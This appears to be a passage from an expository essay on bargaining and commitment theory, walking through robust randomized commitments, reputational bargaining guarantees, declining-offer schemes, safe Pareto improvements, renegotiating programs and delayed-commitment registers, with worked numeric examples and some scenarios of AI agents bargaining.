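Suppose 80 percent of would-be greedy bargainers give way to flat refusal, which earns Alice 4 dollars on average. The Fair Policy earns as much only if about 73 percent give way to it. If only half do, it earns her about 3.10 dollars, still more than she would get by accepting everything. So the Fair Policy is safer if Alice is worried about people who can't or won't adapt, while a firmer policy is better if most people would adapt but doubt that she means it.

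The mixture also leaves out people who would have asked for 5 but demand 8 because her rule offends them. Under the Fair Policy, she loses more from each of them than she gains from a best-responder.

### Leaving a margin for error

The Fair Policy accepts unfair demands almost as often as it can without making them profitable, so if Bob misreads it even slightly, his best response can change. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, analyze this problem for a leader who commits to a random policy. The follower sees only a limited number of the leader's past actions, treats their frequencies as the policy, and best-responds to that.

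In one example, the leader takes a certain action with probability *p*. The follower's response earns the leader *p* if the follower thinks *p* is at most 1/2, and −*p* if it thinks *p* is higher. If the follower observes *p* perfectly, the leader should choose exactly 1/2, which earns 1/2. But if the follower sees only a sample of the leader's behavior, the action will turn up more than half the time in about half of all samples. The leader's gains and losses then roughly cancel, and its average payoff is close to zero. A larger sample doesn't help, because the action is still about as likely as not to turn up more than half the time.

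Muthukumar and Sahai propose moving the commitment slightly away from the edge, into the region where the follower responds as the leader wants. If the leader in the example chooses 0.4, it gives up 0.1 when the follower responds that way. But after 100 observations the follower misjudges the commitment less than 2 percent of the time, and the leader averages about 0.39. The margin can shrink as the follower sees more, and the shortfall from the ideal payoff shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Muthukumar and Sahai also prove that with many observations no policy can do much better, so the leader has little to gain from trying to mislead the follower. In simulated games with random payoffs, in which a defender guards one of five targets, commitments with a margin did much better on average than the ideal ones, even when the attacker had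 made many observations.

Alice can correct her policy in the same way. Suppose Bob has seen her answer 100 demands for 8 dollars and assumes that her policy is to accept at the rate he observed. If her true rate is 61.5 percent, he will observe a rate above 62.5 percent about 42 percent of the time and conclude that demanding 8 pays. Overall, she averages about 3.40 dollars. If she accepts only half of such demands, he makes this mistake less than 1 percent of the time, and she averages about 4.98. The lower rate costs her an average of 23 cents each time Bob demands 8 anyway.

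Flat refusal needs no margin, because a policy with no randomness looks the same in every sample. If Bob never looks at the committed bargainer's record, no margin will help.

### What Alice can secure while knowing little about Bob

*Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality* (Wolitzky, 2011) works out how much a bargainer can guarantee herself without knowing what the other side believes. Alice and Bob divide a sum that loses value as time passes, and either can accept the other's current demand at any moment. Before they start, Alice announces a "posture", a schedule of demands over time under which she never accepts Bob's. With probability ε she becomes committed to it, and Bob can't see whether she has.

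Alice knows only that Bob will do what is best according to some belief, and that this belief assigns probability at least ε to her sticking to her posture. He may be badly wrong about everything else. This is much weaker than assuming that he best-responds to her actual policy.

Alice can guarantee herself a share of 1/(1 − ln ε), where ln is the natural logarithm. If ε is 1 in 10, that is about 30 percent of the sum. This share falls slowly as commitment becomes less likely, to 13 percent at 1 in 1,000 and 7 percent at 1 in a million. The only posture that achieves it is to demand the guaranteed share at the start and raise the demand just fast enough to make up for the delay, until she is demanding everything.

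Alice does worst against a Bob who expects her to give him the whole sum soon unless she is committed, and who therefore waits. But the longer she holds out, the more likely he thinks it is that she is committed. Once he is certain, he accepts, because her demand will only rise. A lower demand makes him certain sooner. He turns down a good offer only if he expects her to give in very soon, so he learns more from each moment she holds out.

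The formula follows from comparing two times. Let *u* be Alice's opening demand as a fraction of the sum, and *r* the rate at which the sum loses value. At time *t* she demands *ue*^(*rt*), and Bob is willing to keep waiting only if he expects her to give in at a rate of *r*/(*ue*^(*rt*)). If she never gives in, Bob becomes certain that she is committed at time *T*, where *e*^(−*rT*) = 1 + *u* ln ε. Her demand reaches the whole sum when *e*^(−*rt*) = *u*. Bob becomes certain before then, while accepting still leaves him something, if 1 + *u* ln ε is greater than *u*, or equivalently if *u* is less than 1/(1 − ln ε).

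To guarantee herself half, Alice therefore needs Bob to believe there is at least a 37 percent chance that she is committed. She can't lower this figure by assuming that Bob reasons more deeply. Wolitzky shows that her guarantee stays the same even if both sides are rational, know this about each other, know that they know it, and so on. Her guarantee is larger if she is more patient than Bob. If she can demand only a constant share, it is smaller by a factor that approaches 2.7 as ε shrinks.

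Bob may also become committed to a posture of his own, with probability δ. This multiplies Alice's guarantee by 1 − δ, because she can secure nothing if he is committed to demanding everything. With ε at 10 percent, she can secure about $3 out of $10 if Bob can't commit, and about $1.50 if δ is 50 percent.

The guarantee also depends on Bob being able to change his mind later. In the ten-dollar game he makes only one demand, so he can't learn from Alice's persistence. If he thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that she will refuse a demand for 8 dollars, he makes that demand, and a committed Alice gets nothing.

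### Offers that get worse for both sides

If Alice can accept an outcome between a fair deal and no deal, a disagreement need not deprive both sides of all the gains from a deal. Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a series of declining offers based on this idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, Alice and Bob would get 12 points each by cooperating throughout a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and 8 each if bargaining failed. Alice thinks 12 each is fair, while Bob sincerely thinks that he should get 13 and she should get 11.

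If Alice accepted 11 for herself and 13 for Bob, she would reward people for having self-serving ideas of fairness. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for Bob, since he then gets less than the 12 he would have had by agreeing with her. This deal gives both of them more than 8, and Bob can accept it too, since Alice gets less than the 11 he considers her fair share.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, suggested a less wasteful version in which each side gets the share that the other considers fair for it. If Alice thinks an even split of 10 dollars is fair and Bob thinks he deserves 6, she gets 4, he gets 5, and they throw away 1 dollar. Under the Fair Policy at its limit, Bob also averages 5 dollars, but Alice averages only 3.33 because they sometimes lose all the money.

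Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's version gives Bob no reason to be honest. He gets 5 dollars from Alice whatever he says he deserves, so if he wants even slightly to hurt her, he can say 8 and leave her with 2. Yudkowsky raised the related problem that if a few people will accept an unfair split, everyone gains by claiming to deserve more, and when two people who do this meet, they destroy much of the value they could have split. The penalty for an inflated claim therefore has to outweigh the occasional gain. If claiming 8 costs Bob 50 cents against people like Alice and gains him 3 dollars from anyone who gives in, he should stay honest unless more than about 14 percent of people give in.

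*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives the example of Clippy, an agent that won't take part in the procedure at all. Suppose, for illustration, that Clippy demands 8 and believes Friendly will give in 80 percent of the time if a clash would leave both with nothing. Clippy then expects 6.4. With the procedure, each side would get 3 after a clash. If Friendly would then give in only 40 percent of the time, Clippy expects 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, so it opts out. If Friendly would still give in 80 percent of the time, Clippy expects 7 and joins.

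### Keeping the demands and changing the clash

Safe Pareto improvements leave no party worse off, no matter how each would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to send troops to claim it. If both send troops, the countries fight a devastating war.

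The countries can instead tell their representatives to raise no army, to make any demand by sending only a political leader, and to treat conflicting demands from two leaders as if they were as bad as the war. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives the same ones, since an unarmed country would otherwise be open to invasion. The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, two leaders now make conflicting demands and nobody is hurt.

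Neither country has to estimate how likely war was or agree on who deserves the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that the representatives ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the parties pay each other. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede, because swerving is always better. But the players can agree to play a "token game", in which they choose symbolic moves and then carry out the actions and payments they have assigned to the result.

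| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first player dares and the second swerves in the token game, the second concedes in the actual game and the first pays them 3. The token game moves every payoff halfway toward 5, so it preserves the players' incentives. Both may still be convinced that the other will swerve, and they may still clash, but they lose less if they do.

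Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, payments made such improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did. If the players can also make deals that depend on the result with an outside party, almost any game allows an improvement unless one player's gain is always the other's loss. The parties don't have to read each other's code for this. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, they studied commitments that others can check after the fact, which courts could enforce through ordinary contracts.

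### Programs that renegotiate

An improvement that helps everyone may still fail because each side must choose to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues examine this choice for programs that can read each other's code. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program that makes its owner's original demand. If the other side doesn't renegotiate, the renegotiation program follows the ordinary one. If both sides renegotiate and their original demands clash, each lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and they take one on both lists. In the earlier scheduling example, two assistants that insist on different meeting times could fall back on the third slot, which is worth 1 to each person, instead of missing the meeting.

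DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda gives an example with much higher stakes, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. If both were renegotiation programs, they would still make these demands, but when the demands clashed, both would propose to fight for control without the device.

The main theorem guarantees each party at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the Chicken game from earlier sections, where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100, that lowest payoff is −1, which a driver gets by swerving while the other goes straight. So neither driver can end up worse off than by giving in completely.

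This guarantee is a large gain if a conflict would be worse than surrender, and otherwise no gain. In the ten-dollar game with only two possible demands, Alice would get at least 2 and Bob at least 5. But if they can split the money in any way, giving all of it to either player is also efficient. Each is then guaranteed only zero, which they would get from a refusal anyway.

Alice would use such a program because she can make it by adding a fallback to whatever program she would have chosen anyway. The fallback applies only when she would otherwise get less than the guaranteed amount, and it offers Bob no more than he would get by giving in to her, unless he was already getting more. Neither is worse off if Bob accepts the fallback, and nothing changes if he doesn't. The offer has to depend on Bob's program, because a fallback that was always available could replace a better deal that he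 would have accepted.

This argument requires her to be certain that offering the fallback won't make Bob bargain harder. The usual defense is that he has no reason to, since the fallback gives him nothing he couldn't get by conceding. The theorem also shows only that she loses nothing by adding the fallback, so the argument requires her to prefer adding it when she is otherwise indifferent. She still has to make an assumption about how Bob will react to her policy, even though she doesn't have to expect him to best-respond to her demand.

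Chicken illustrates what happens if that assumption fails. Suppose both drivers know that a crash will give each of them a payoff of −1 instead of −100. If Alice thinks Bob will swerve with probability *s*, her expected payoff is 6*s* − 1 from going straight and *s* − 1 from swerving, so going straight is better if there is any chance that he will swerve. Drivers who take the fallback into account will therefore clash far more often, and the improvement works as intended only if they choose as if the original crash were still possible.

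DiGiovanni's agenda describes two ways to make this condition precise. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the demand it would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. An AI that demands 60 percent from everyone satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent without the prospect of a fallback. Researchers have not settled which condition a counterpart should insist on.

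The agenda also lists doubts about the theorem itself. The proof assumes that the parties commit independently, although unpublished work suggests that its main argument may hold without this assumption. An agent might also respond to a crude fact about its counterpart, such as whether it renegotiates at all, and bargain harder against everyone who does. Lukas Finnveden found a more specific flaw. The published program offers its fallback to anyone who uses the same general kind of program, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Withholding the fallback from counterparts that do this seems to fix the problem, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed that the proof works with this change.

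Each side also has to verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, which was the obstacle to reassuring Clippy. Surrogate goals may avoid this problem. An agent with a surrogate goal designs its successor to care about some new, harmless thing slightly more than about the agent's original goal. Someone who wants to threaten the successor then does better to target the new thing, and carrying out that threat doesn't damage the original goal. Others might need to check only that the agent has changed its goals and handed over the bargaining. But the change probably has to come before any other commitments, because an agent that expects to be safe from threats when it sets its demands has less reason to keep them moderate.

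### A delay before commitments bind

Another proposal would give the parties time to discover a clash before it became final. They would publish their commitments in a shared, timestamped register, and no commitment would bind until a fixed period had passed. Before that period ended, each party would seal a decision to keep or withdraw its commitment, and reveal it only afterward. The party that published later could make its decision depend on the earlier party's.

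Suppose Alice publishes a commitment to go straight in Chicken, and Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Once he sees the clash, he can seal a decision to withdraw if she doesn't. She keeps her commitment, so he swerves. He could still go straight and hope she withdraws, but the rules give him a safe alternative and make clear to both who should yield.

The register would have to be the only convincing way to commit, because an AI that can bind itself elsewhere may prefer to do so. DiGiovanni notes that an AI may refuse to make its commitment revocable, since others could exploit revocability by making high demands.

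The delay also wouldn't stop parties from racing. In the earlier example, an AI that locked in its demand alone got 60 percent of a resource, and two that both locked in got nothing. With the register, the one that published second would withdraw and take 40 percent. If each had an even chance of being first, an AI whose rival published would get 50 percent on average by publishing too, and 40 percent by waiting. If its rival waited, it would get 60 percent by publishing and 50 percent by waiting. Both would therefore hurry to publish, but the slower one would still get 40 percent instead of nothing.
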